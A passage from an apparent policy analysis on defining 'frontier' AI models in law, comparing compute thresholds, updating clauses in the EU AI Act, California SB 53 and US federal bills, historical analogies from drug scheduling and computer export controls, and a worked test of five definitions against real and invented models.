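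The reasoning applies to AI only where an inspector has the same difficulty. A company that finds an unlabelled model file on its servers may not know whether it is a harmless relative of a listed model or the listed model with a few changes. A law could require approval for every model in that family until someone has compared the parameters. The same reasoning doesn't justify covering a model that runs only on its developer's servers, because a regulator can ask the developer what it is.

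### Which combination for which failure

| Failure | Combination that answers it | Cost in delay | Likely subject of litigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient models stay under the compute threshold | Compute "or" measured ability | The model must exist before anyone can test it | Whether the test was fair |
| Heavy duties fall on small developers | Compute "and" developer size | Up to a year under SB 53 | Which companies are affiliates |
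| The threshold catches harmless models | Presumption with rebuttal | Five months for iMessage and Bing; no deadline in the AI Act | What the company must prove |
| A dangerous model is below every threshold | Designation under published criteria | 8 months for iPadOS, 17 for MetLife | Whether officials followed their own criteria |
| Inspectors cannot tell listed products from others | Listing look-alikes | A year for the sharks, after the vote | Whether the resemblance is real |

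A single statute can use most of these methods if it attaches them to different duties. A wide definition, with its criteria joined by "or", suits a duty to send the regulator a short notice. A narrower definition with a size condition suits audits and security rules. A ban on release should depend on an individual decision, with reasons and a hearing.

The drafter also has to decide whether duties apply while a company contests its model's coverage. If duties begin only after the last appeal, a company with good lawyers can keep a dangerous model on sale for years. If they begin at once, as in the AI Act, the regulator has little reason to decide quickly. A statute can impose the duties immediately but lift them automatically if the regulator does not answer a rebuttal within, say, 90 days. That would press both sides to act quickly, though it would also exempt some dangerous models if the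 regulator had too few staff to review the rebuttals.

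## Changing the definition after the law is passed

A definition that suits the models of 2026 will probably be wrong by 2028, whatever thresholds, names and exceptions it uses. An updating clause in the law specifies who may change the definition, how and how often. Without one, the legislature has to pass another law to change the definition.

The table compares two laws and two federal bills. The last is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025.

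| Law or bill | Who decides | What can change | Delay after the decision | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | The compute threshold, up or down | Three months, or six if extended | The European Parliament or the Council |
| California SB 53 | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state department | Anything | Usually until the next January | The governor, by veto |
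| FRONTIER Act | An Under Secretary of Commerce | Thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, upwards only | At least 180 days | Congress, or a court |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Congress, on a proposal from the Energy Secretary | The whole definition | None specified | Either house, by not voting for it |

### Europe's unused power

Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this by a delegated act, a measure that changes a detail of a law under a power the law itself grants. Under Article 97, the Commission first consults experts from every member state. Once it adopts the change, the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to amend the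 threshold. That power lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless either opposes the renewal.

That is quick for legislation, but the threshold is still 10^25 FLOP. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to spare their own companies, and that the Commission planned to brief governments on an update in September 2025. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026), which summarises a report on an internal note, lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still had not committed to a change, though tens of models were about to pass the threshold.

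The wording may be part of the problem. The European Commission describes systemic risk as coming mainly from the most advanced models "at any given point in time", which favours raising the threshold as training runs grow. But Article 51 also requires the Commission to consider algorithmic improvements, which favour lowering it. France and someone who wanted the Act to cover Kimi K2.5 could therefore cite the same paragraph to support opposite changes.

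Article 51 also sets no date for a decision. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) proposed regular reviews, with regulators and expert groups assessing the threshold between them. A fixed date would at least require the Commission to explain why it had left the threshold unchanged.

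### Advice and approval

An earlier version of California's SB 53 let the state's Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Legislators removed that power to answer opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Instead, the Department of Technology sends the legislature recommended changes every year, with its first report due by January 1, 2027. If legislators adopted a change in 2027, it would normally take effect in January 2028.

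The department will also learn least about the models that might justify lowering the compute threshold. The law only encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold, and a company with no model above it has no duty to report. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) still lists which companies the law should cover as one of the choices California faces in implementing SB 53. A legislature that relies on advice could let the department ask developers for information about models trained with as little as a tenth of the threshold compute.

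The Hawley-Blumenthal bill also sets its initial threshold at 10^26 operations. Under the text published by the U.S. Congress, the Energy Secretary may propose a new definition by rule, but it has no effect until Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it. Like an ordinary law, a joint resolution needs a majority in both houses and the President's signature. The clause therefore gives the Secretary little more than the power to suggest a change, unless Congress also commits to voting by a certain date.

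The bill's drafters had reason to be cautious. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that a developer could not release a covered model without taking part in federal testing, and would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. Letting one official extend that ban to more models is a bigger step than letting the official extend a reporting requirement.

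An American law could not simply copy the European check. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that one house of Congress acting alone cannot cancel an official's decision. To overturn a new rule, both houses must pass a measure and send it to the President. The main choice left to the drafter is what happens if Congress does nothing. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the old definition stays in force, while under the ordinary American procedure for regulations, the agency's new definition takes effect.

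### A threshold that can only rise

The FRONTIER Act, as released by the U.S. House of Representatives, lets the Under Secretary of Commerce "increase" the compute threshold and the money thresholds that separate large developers from small ones. At least once every two years the Under Secretary must decide whether an increase is warranted and publish the reasons. An increase takes effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule.

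Suppose a model needs 10^26 FLOP to acquire a dangerous ability when the Act passes, and that the compute needed falls by a factor of 6 each year, the central estimate from Ho and colleagues. By the first review, two years later, a developer would need

10^26 ÷ 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP,

which costs about $4 million at $2 per chip-hour. The Under Secretary could publish a finding that no increase was warranted, but could not bring the new model within the Act.

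This limit could prevent the Under Secretary from following the bill's own instructions. The Under Secretary must set each threshold at the level best calculated to cover the models that present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest, taking account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". The Under Secretary might conclude that the right figure was 10^25 but would have no power to adopt it. The bill gives the Under Secretary one indirect way to widen coverage. The Under Secretary must write criteria for what counts as a "substantial modification", and the computation used for such a modification counts towards the threshold. Broad criteria might move a model from 9 × 10^25 to just over the threshold, but they could not bring in one trained with 3 × 10^24.

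There is a serious case for letting an official raise the threshold but not lower it. A start-up that plans a training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP can tell its investors that no official will bring it under the Act halfway through. An administration that disliked open-weight models could not lower the threshold to burden the small companies that make them. Because some duties carry penalties, it is reasonable for Congress to let an official release people from those duties but keep for itself the power to impose them on new people.

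The case for allowing only increases is strong for the money thresholds, since inflation gradually brings smaller companies above any fixed sum. It is weaker for the compute threshold. A small developer would stay in the Act's lowest tier, so lowering the compute threshold would require it to do some paperwork but not to undergo an annual audit. Congress could protect planning in a less restrictive way by allowing reductions with a longer notice period and a fixed minimum for the threshold.

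Even an increase would be slow. If public comment and drafting took nine months, the 180-day wait would bring the total to about 15 months. If the largest training run continued to grow by a factor of 4.6 a year, it would then be nearly seven times as big as when the official began.

### How fast a list can grow

American drug law has the longest record of emergency additions to a list. Ordinary scheduling took 6 to 12 months, and chemists sold new "designer drugs" in the meantime. In 1984 Congress let the Attorney General place a drug in Schedule I temporarily, after 30 days' notice, if that was necessary "to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". The Attorney General has to consider three factors (the pattern of abuse, its scale and the risk to public health) instead of the usual eight. An order originally lasted one year, with a possible six-month extension. Since 2012 it has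 lasted two years, with a possible one-year extension.

Daniel and Lyrissa Touby challenged the power after agents found their home laboratory for making Euphoria, a stimulant that the DEA had temporarily listed. They argued that Congress had unconstitutionally given an official its power to define crimes. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the arrangement. It found that the "imminent hazard" test and the required factors limited the official's discretion enough, even if a power to create crimes needed more specific limits than other powers. The Act barred courts from reviewing a temporary order directly, but a defendant could still challenge the order at trial.

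A law that gives a minister the power to list AI models should say whether an agency may use that power. Federal appeals courts threw out some early convictions involving MDMA, or ecstasy, because the DEA had listed the drug using a power that Congress had given to the Attorney General, who had not yet formally passed it to the agency.

The DEA temporarily listed 25 substances between 1985 and 2010 and about 40 in the following six years, but it still usually acted late. US customs officers found JWH-018, a synthetic cannabinoid, in a shipment in December 2008. The DEA gave notice in November 2010, and the listing took effect in March 2011, 27 months after the discovery. The DEA listed isotonitazene, a nitazene opioid, in August 2020, about a year after it first appeared in American laboratories in 2019. In both cases the formal procedure took three months or less. Most of the delay came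 earlier, while officials gathered evidence of harm.

An AI regulator could act faster if it tested models before release, because it would not have to wait for injuries. A regulator that learned about models from the news would gain little from a 30-day procedure. If developers keep releasing major models every few months, many two-year listings would outlast their usefulness, so a temporary listing for AI should probably expire after about six months.

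Thirty days' notice can be enough to prevent a mistake. In August 2016 the DEA announced that it would temporarily list the two main active compounds in kratom, a Southeast Asian plant that some people take for pain or opioid withdrawal. Users protested, members of Congress from both parties objected, and the agency withdrew the plan in October.

### How a number aged

From 1991 the United States measured computers for export in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. In 1994 it raised its definition of a supercomputer from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS. The next year President Clinton set separate limits for different groups of countries. For one group, which included China and Russia, the limits also depended on the buyer. The table gives the level above which an exporter needed a licence to sell to that group.

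| Announced | Military buyers (MTOPS) | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The limit for military buyers rose 95-fold in a little over six years, equivalent to roughly doubling every year. But it stayed at 2,000 for almost four of those years while ordinary computers caught up. By the autumn of 1999 an Apple desktop, the Power Mac G4, exceeded the limit, and Apple ran a television advertisement in which tanks surrounded the machine.

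Congress had made the limits harder to change. From 1997 exporters had to notify the government before selling these countries any computer above 2,000 MTOPS, and the President could raise that figure only after reporting to Congress and waiting 180 days. As a result, the increase to 6,500 that Clinton announced in July 1999 did not apply to notifications until January 2000. On February 1 the administration announced that 6,500 was also too low. Later that year Congress cut the wait to 60 days. The FRONTIER Act would bring back the 180-day wait for a technology that is changing faster.

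Raising the number did not keep MTOPS useful as a measure, because a buyer could link several uncontrolled computers into a cluster that did the work of a controlled one. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, called the system ineffective. The government replaced MTOPS in 2006 with a different measure of peak performance. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes several years before the limits worked again, if they ever did. An official who could change only the number, as under the FRONTIER Act, could not have replaced the measure.

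A computer below the new limits that could help a military laboratory in 1996 could do the same work in 2002. The government stopped controlling such computers because similar machines were on sale around the world, so a licence requirement cost American companies sales without keeping the technology from anybody. This is also the best argument for raising an AI threshold. Once anyone can download a model with a certain ability, restricting another model with that ability achieves less. But a law may still usefully require that model's developer to report accidents, which an export licence could not do.

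### What American courts allow

A federal agency that changes a definition usually has to publish a proposal, take public comments, respond to them and then publish the final rule at least 30 to 60 days before it takes effect. White House review of economically significant rules typically adds several months. An agency can skip some or all of the notice and waiting for "good cause", as the Bureau of Industry and Security did when it put part of its October 2023 chip rules into effect without the normal 30-day wait. Congress can also shorten or lengthen the process by statute. The FRONTIER Act adopts the ordinary procedure, including the good-cause exception, but the Act's separate 180-day delay has no exception.

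The agency also needs legal authority for the new definition. For 40 years, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, a practice known as *Chevron* deference. The Department of Energy won the dispute over whether a 3-horsepower motor could be "small" this way. The Supreme Court ended the practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. In her dissent, Justice Elena Kagan cited future rules constraining AI as an example of what courts would now control.

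*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* gives an example based on the May 2024 text of SB 1047, which covered models likely to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Suppose Congress enacted that wording, and an agency published a new compute figure each year for developers to use. If the statute did not expressly let the agency set the figure, a developer could ask a court to ignore it. Congress could address this by stating in the statute that the agency may define the term and update the definition. *Loper Bright* still allows Congress to grant that power expressly.

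Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court first named in *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022), an agency also needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide a matter of great economic or political significance. Suppose Congress let an agency set the "technical conditions" for a licensing scheme, and the agency used a compute threshold for ten years. If a new kind of AI then needed very little compute, the agency might want to switch to a capability test. A sceptical court could find that "technical conditions" was not clear enough to authorise licensing a new and valuable part of the industry. A drafter who expects compute to fail as a measure should therefore state in the statute that the agency may replace it, for example with measured capability.

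Congress must also give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. Courts have applied this test leniently, and the Supreme Court has struck down statutes for failing it in only two cases, both in 1935. Some justices want a stricter test, but in 2025 the Court kept the existing one, 6–3, when it upheld a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service. An instruction to cover models that could materially help someone cause a mass-casualty attack would very likely pass, since the Court accepted "imminent hazard to the public safety" in a criminal law in *Touby*. These limits apply to federal agencies, while state agencies are bound by their own states' constitutions and procedures.

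### Changes that nobody has to make

A statute can avoid some of these delays by indexing its thresholds, so that they change automatically according to a formula. In 2000 Congress set one of the thresholds for reporting a merger at $50 million and ordered yearly adjustments for growth in the economy. By 2025 the threshold had risen to $126.4 million without another vote in Congress. Indexing also suits revenue thresholds in AI law. At 3% inflation, California's $500 million threshold would lose about a quarter of its real value in ten years if it were not adjusted.

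Indexing compute is riskier because nobody publishes an official rate. Suppose a law divides its threshold by 3 each year to follow improving efficiency, and the true factor is 6. After four years the threshold is

(6 ÷ 3)^4 = 16

times too high. That is a large error, but a threshold that had never moved would be 6^4, or about 1,300, times too high. A rough index can therefore be much better than none, provided that it moves in the right direction. It also needs a floor. Dividing 10^26 by 6 every year for eight years gives 6 × 10^19, which a single modern chip can perform in under two days.

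With a relative threshold, legislators don't have to guess how fast training compute will grow. A law could cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest known run. If the largest run was 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. But if one company then announced a run of 10^28, the threshold would jump to 10^27, and its rivals' existing models would no longer be covered, although they had not changed. Using the tenth-largest run as the reference would make the threshold steadier. It would still depend on figures that most developers keep secret, so a regulator would first need the power to collect them.

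An expiry date gives legislators a deadline for deciding whether to keep a law. The Hawley-Blumenthal testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. If legislators do nothing, the law ends whether or not it still works, as happened to the federal assault weapons ban in 2004. A drafter can instead make only the numerical threshold expire, with a default figure that takes over if nobody sets a new one.

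For a federal law aimed at a specific danger, an updating clause could combine these methods:

> (1) The regulator must review the compute threshold by March 1 each year and publish its decision with reasons.
>
> (2) The regulator may by rule raise or lower the threshold, or replace training compute with measured capability or another measure, so that this Act covers the models that could cause the harm described in section 1 and as few others as practicable.
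>
> (3) A change that only removes duties takes effect on publication. Any other change takes effect 90 days later. No change may lower the threshold below 10^24 operations.
>
> (4) If a model below the threshold poses an imminent danger of that harm, the regulator may list it by name for up to six months, after giving the developer its reasons and 14 days to reply.
>
> (5) If the regulator misses the deadline in paragraph (1), the threshold falls to one-third of its current value on June 1, but not below the minimum in paragraph (3), until the regulator publishes a decision.

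The minimum in paragraph (3) is 10^24 operations, which would cost about $1.4 million in rented chips. This would let the regulator cover Kimi K2.5 but leave out most university projects. Paragraph (5) gives developers a reason to press for a timely review, because they would bear the consequences of a late one. Some would take on duties through no fault of their own, so the clause is fair only if the duties at the lowest tier are light. The 14 days in paragraph (4) would be too long if an attack were already under way. In that case, a legislature might let the regulator act first and hear the developer within a week.

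## Testing a draft definition on real and invented models

A drafter can find many of a definition's faults before enactment by trying it on about ten models and counting its mistakes. The procedure has six steps:

1. Write down the harm, and decide which models the law should cover before applying any definition to them.
2. Choose eight to ten real models, including some that the law should leave alone, and record each one's developer, training compute and test scores.
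3. Apply the draft definition and its rivals to every model as of a single date.
4. Count the models each definition misses and the models it wrongly covers, and decide how much worse one mistake is than the other.
5. Change the doubtful figures and see whether the result changes.
6. Add invented models that might escape, then repeat the test for a date two years ahead.

The order of the first two steps matters, because someone who already favours a definition can easily pick models that suit it. Ideally, two people do the first step separately and settle their disagreements before anyone applies a numerical threshold.

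### Ten models

Suppose a law requires developers to test whether their models can break into widely used software, and to guard the parameters of those that can. Suppose evaluators have also found that models about as capable as Grok 4 give real help to an unskilled attacker, while weaker models do not. That finding is invented. Nobody has published results from a single hacking test of all ten models below, so this example uses their scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index instead. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

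| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Score | Should the law cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-70B | Meta | April 2024 | 7.9 × 10^24 | 122.7 | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 139.9 | No |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 139.2 | No |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 137.7 | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 3.4 × 10^25 | 140.5 | No |
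| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 | Yes |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 | Yes |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 | Yes |
| GLM 5.3 | Z.ai | 2026 | No firm figure | Hacking score used | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 2026 | No firm figure | 174 | Yes |

Any cut-off from 143 to 147 would divide these models the same way. The score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes from Anthropic's own version of the index, as 机器之心 reports it. The two versions differ by at most two points on GPT-4.5, o1 and o3.

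GLM 5.3 is on the list because it built working attacks on the Firefox browser in a test. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the open-weight model did this for six versions of the browser, at about $1,000 each, by working out the flaws from fixes that had not yet reached users. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts its hacking ability six to seven months behind that of the best closed models.

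The two newest models, GLM 5.3 and Fable 5.2, have no firm compute figure, but a test without them would show only how a definition handles old models. Almost every leading model of the past year lacks even a crude estimate (Ritchie 2026, *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*). For GLM 5.3, the best clue is the earlier GLM-5, which took about 7 × 10^24 by the usual formula. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26. A commenter replying to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, noted that the Fable models could be exceptions and used a guess of 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5. The test below puts GLM 5.3 under 10^25 and Fable 5.2 over 10^26, and then tries the alternatives.

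### Five definitions applied

The test date is early December 2026, and every model counts as still in use. The revenue condition follows California's, which counts affiliates' revenue, so xAI meets it through the social network X. To meet the one-year rule, a model must match the score of 154 that Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro, the best model a year earlier. GLM 5.3 qualifies on its hacking score. The fixed list dates from December 2025, and its author is assumed to have applied the same standard without mistakes, an assumption that favors the list.

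A question mark means that the developer has not published enough to settle the answer and that an error of a factor of ten or less would change it.

| Model | Should be covered | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 and $500 million | Within a year of the best | List from December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-70B | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Grok 3 | No | Yes | Yes? | Yes? | No | No |
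| GPT-4.5 | No | Yes | Yes? | Yes? | No | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | Yes? | No? | No? | No | No |
| Grok 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes? | Yes? | No | Yes |
| GPT-5 | Yes | Yes? | No? | No? | No | Yes |
| Kimi K2.5 | Yes | No? | No | No | No | No |
| GLM 5.3 | Yes | No? | No | No | Yes | No |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes? | Yes? | Yes | No |

None of the five definitions covers Kimi K2.5. Moonshot trained it with too little compute for either threshold and released it a month too late for the list, and by December its score was too low for the one-year rule. The score may overstate its capability, because Epoch AI has some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to benchmarks. If the law should not cover it after all, each definition makes one fewer error and their ranking stays the same.

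The fixed list covers the two oldest of the five intended models, and the one-year rule covers the two newest. A law that joined them with "or" would cover those four and no other models.

The list aged quickly because the leading model changes often. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 led the index for about a year from March 2023, but as of July 2026 no later model had led for much more than three months. A year-old list of leading models therefore probably predates at least three changes of leader.

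The $500 million condition makes no difference here because every model above 10^26 came from a large company. These ten models are therefore a poor test of the condition. To test it, a drafter would need a large model from a small developer, which at present would have to be an invented example.

### Which mistake is worse

Two shares summarise the results: how many of the intended models a definition covers, and how many of the models it covers were intended. To rank the definitions, a drafter also has to say how many wrongly covered models are as bad as one missed model. If that number is r,

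cost = r × (models missed) + (models wrongly covered).

| Definition | Intended models covered | Covered models that were intended | Cost if r = 1 | Cost if r = 3 | Cost if r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 3 of 6 (50%) | 5 | 9 | 23 |
| 10^26 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 2 of 4 (50%) | 5 | 11 | 32 |
| 10^26 and $500 million | 2 of 5 (40%) | 2 of 4 (50%) | 5 | 11 | 32 |
| Within a year of the best | 2 of 5 (40%) | 2 of 2 (100%) | 3 | 9 | 30 |
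| List from December 2025 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 2 of 2 (100%) | 3 | 9 | 30 |

On these figures, the 10^25 threshold performs best when r is above 3, and the list and the one-year rule perform best when r is below 3. The 10^26 threshold never performs best. Because the test uses only ten models, reclassifying one changes the share of intended models covered by about 20 points, so small differences are not meaningful.

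The right value of r depends on the duty. It may well be above 10 for a one-page notice, but close to 1 for a ban on release.

David Sacks argues that the lower threshold, 10^25 FLOP, would burden smaller developers and give richer ones an edge (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). In this test, the three models that 10^25 wrongly covers belong to OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, none of which is small. This is weak evidence against Sacks, since none of the ten models tested is a small developer's model near the threshold. He also put leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, which is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic disclosed four days later.

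Sam McCandlish of Anthropic worries more about models that a definition misses. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports him saying that an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, fell outside regulation because the rules relied only on a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs. Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect his company more than most because he believes it trains models more efficiently than its rivals.

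### Changing the doubtful figures

Epoch AI labels its compute estimates "Confident" if they should be within a factor of 3 of the true value, "Likely" if within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" if within a factor of 30. A copy of Epoch's database on DataHub has columns for the lower and upper bounds and for the base model, so a reviewer can quickly see which results could easily change.

GPT-5 matters most because which compute threshold scores better depends on its training compute, which is unpublished. The estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 is speculative, and the model would cross 10^26 if the true figure were only about 1.5 times as high. The 10^26 threshold would then miss two intended models and wrongly cover two others. It would beat the 10^25 threshold by one point at every value of r, because both would miss the same two models and only 10^25 would wrongly cover Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It would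 also beat the list and the one-year rule whenever r was above 2.

Other changes favor the 10^25 threshold instead. If Fable 5.2 took less than 10^26, the higher threshold would cover only one of the five intended models, Grok 4. If GLM 5.3 was above 10^25, the lower threshold would miss only Kimi K2.5 and would be the best definition by this measure whenever r was above 1.5. In all these versions, the 10^25 threshold misses no more intended models than the 10^26 threshold, since any model above the higher threshold is also above the lower one.

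Claude Opus 4 would be another doubtful test case. Epoch AI estimates its compute at 1.5 × 10^26, with a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that testers did not find Grok 4 markedly better than Opus 4, so Opus 4 may belong among the models the definition is meant to cover.

Developers could replace most of these question marks with figures in a day. In *AI leaders say they want transparency*, Bachler (2026) argues that AI companies already track their training compute and should have to publish it. A legislature about to write a compute threshold has an even better reason to ask for the figures, in confidence if necessary.

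### Changing which models the law should cover

The ranking depends heavily on where the danger begins, which better data cannot settle. If evaluators decided that models at Grok 3's level, about 139, were already dangerous, eight of the ten would be intended models. A list made a year ago to that standard would cover five of them and nothing else. The 10^25 threshold would also cover five but would wrongly add GPT-4.5, so the list would rank above the threshold at any value of r.

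Now suppose that only models above 155 were dangerous. The law should then cover Fable 5.2, and also GLM 5.3 because of its hacking score. The one-year rule would classify all ten models correctly. The 10^25 threshold would cover five harmless models and miss GLM 5.3, while the year-old list would cover neither dangerous model.

So a different definition does best under each of three reasonable views of the danger. The test also gives the one-year rule an advantage, because it uses the same index to determine which models are dangerous and which ones the rule covers. In a real test, a drafter should judge danger by trials of the harmful task itself. The count also gives every model equal weight, though an open-weight model on thousands of private computers may deserve more than one its developer can switch off.

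### Four invented models

Real models show how a definition handles products that mostly came before it. Invented ones can show what companies might do in response. The law should cover all four of these:

- **A renamed model.** A large company trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP in November 2025, and it scored 155. The list names it. In December 2026 the company relaunches it unchanged under another name.
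- **A model just below the number.** A large company stops a training run at 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the model matches the best of its day.
- **A small derived model.** Five people train an 8-billion-parameter model on a covered model's answers, solely to find software flaws. Their own training takes 2 × 10^23 FLOP.
- **An unknown entrant.** A start-up that did not exist in December 2025 raises $2 billion, earns nothing, and trains a leading model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

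| Invented model | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 and $500 million | Within a year of the best | List from December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for now | No |
| Just below the number | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Small and derived | No | No | No | Only on a hacking test | No |
| Unknown entrant | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The list misses all four if it goes by name alone. A successor clause would bring back the renamed model but not the start-up's.

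The company that stopped at 9.5 × 10^25 gave up very little performance. In Ho and colleagues' formula, a 5% cut in compute lowers a model's score by 0.168 × ln(1 ÷ 0.95) ≈ 0.009, and better methods add about 0.297 a year, so the company can make up the loss in 11 days. Going from 10^26 to just under 10^25 would mean giving up about 1.3 years of such progress, a loss few companies could accept in a competitive market. A reviewer can do this calculation for any threshold, and it is often more useful than arguing about whether developers would try to avoid the law.

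The small derived model is the hardest to cover. Adding the original model's compute to its total, as the European guidelines do for distillation, would bring it over both thresholds. A general index might miss it. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models can score low despite being very capable in their own field, so for a law about hacking, the one-year rule should use a test of hacking ability.

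Among the real and invented cases, the $500 million condition changes the result only for the start-up. It exempts the start-up even though the company could afford to guard its parameters.

### The same test in December 2028

The forecast for 2028 makes three assumptions. The first is that the compute of frontier language models keeps growing about fivefold a year, as Epoch AI finds it has. The largest run Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4's, at 5 × 10^26. If that is still the largest today, two more years of growth give 1.25 × 10^28. The second assumption is that the best score keeps rising by 14 points a year, as Epoch AI finds it has since September 2024. That would take it from 174 to 188 in December 2027 and 202 a year later. The third assumption is that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 6 a year.

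A model as capable as Fable 5.2 would then need

3 × 10^26 ÷ 6² ≈ 8 × 10^24 FLOP,

if the guess about Fable is right. One as capable as Kimi K2.5, almost three years after its release, would need about 3 × 10^22, or some $45,000 worth of rented chips at today's price.

| Invented model of December 2028 | Training compute (FLOP) | Score | 10^25 | 10^26, with or without the revenue condition | Within a year of the best | List from December 2025 |
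|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run, by a big company | 1.25 × 10^28 | 202 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Efficient rival, also from a big company | 9 × 10^25 | 200 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Open-weight model as capable as Fable 5.2 | 8 × 10^24 | 174 | No | No | No | No |
| University model as capable as Kimi K2.5 | 3 × 10^22 | 148 | No | No | No | No |

If models at Grok 4's level are still dangerous in 2028, the law should cover all four models. The 10^25 threshold and the one-year rule would each cover two of them, the 10^26 threshold would cover one, and the old list would cover none. None of the definitions would cover a model it shouldn't among these four, because even the weakest would be dangerous.

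Developers could plausibly build the efficient rival. Kaplan thinks a developer may be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26, according to 机器之心. If he is right and most companies do this, the 10^26 threshold could miss nearly every leading model.

The open-weight model stays below 10^25 only if better methods cut the compute it needs by more than a factor of about 5.5 a year. Published estimates of this factor range from well below 5.5 to well above it, so a reviewer should also run the forecast at factors of 3 and 10.

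An ability that is dangerous in 2026 may be harmless by 2028 if software companies have used stronger models to find and repair the flaws that a weaker one can exploit. In that case, the law might need to cover only the two leading models, and both the 10^25 threshold and the one-year rule would classify all four models correctly. Before relying on this forecast, a drafter should ask people who defend computer networks how quickly they expect to repair those flaws.
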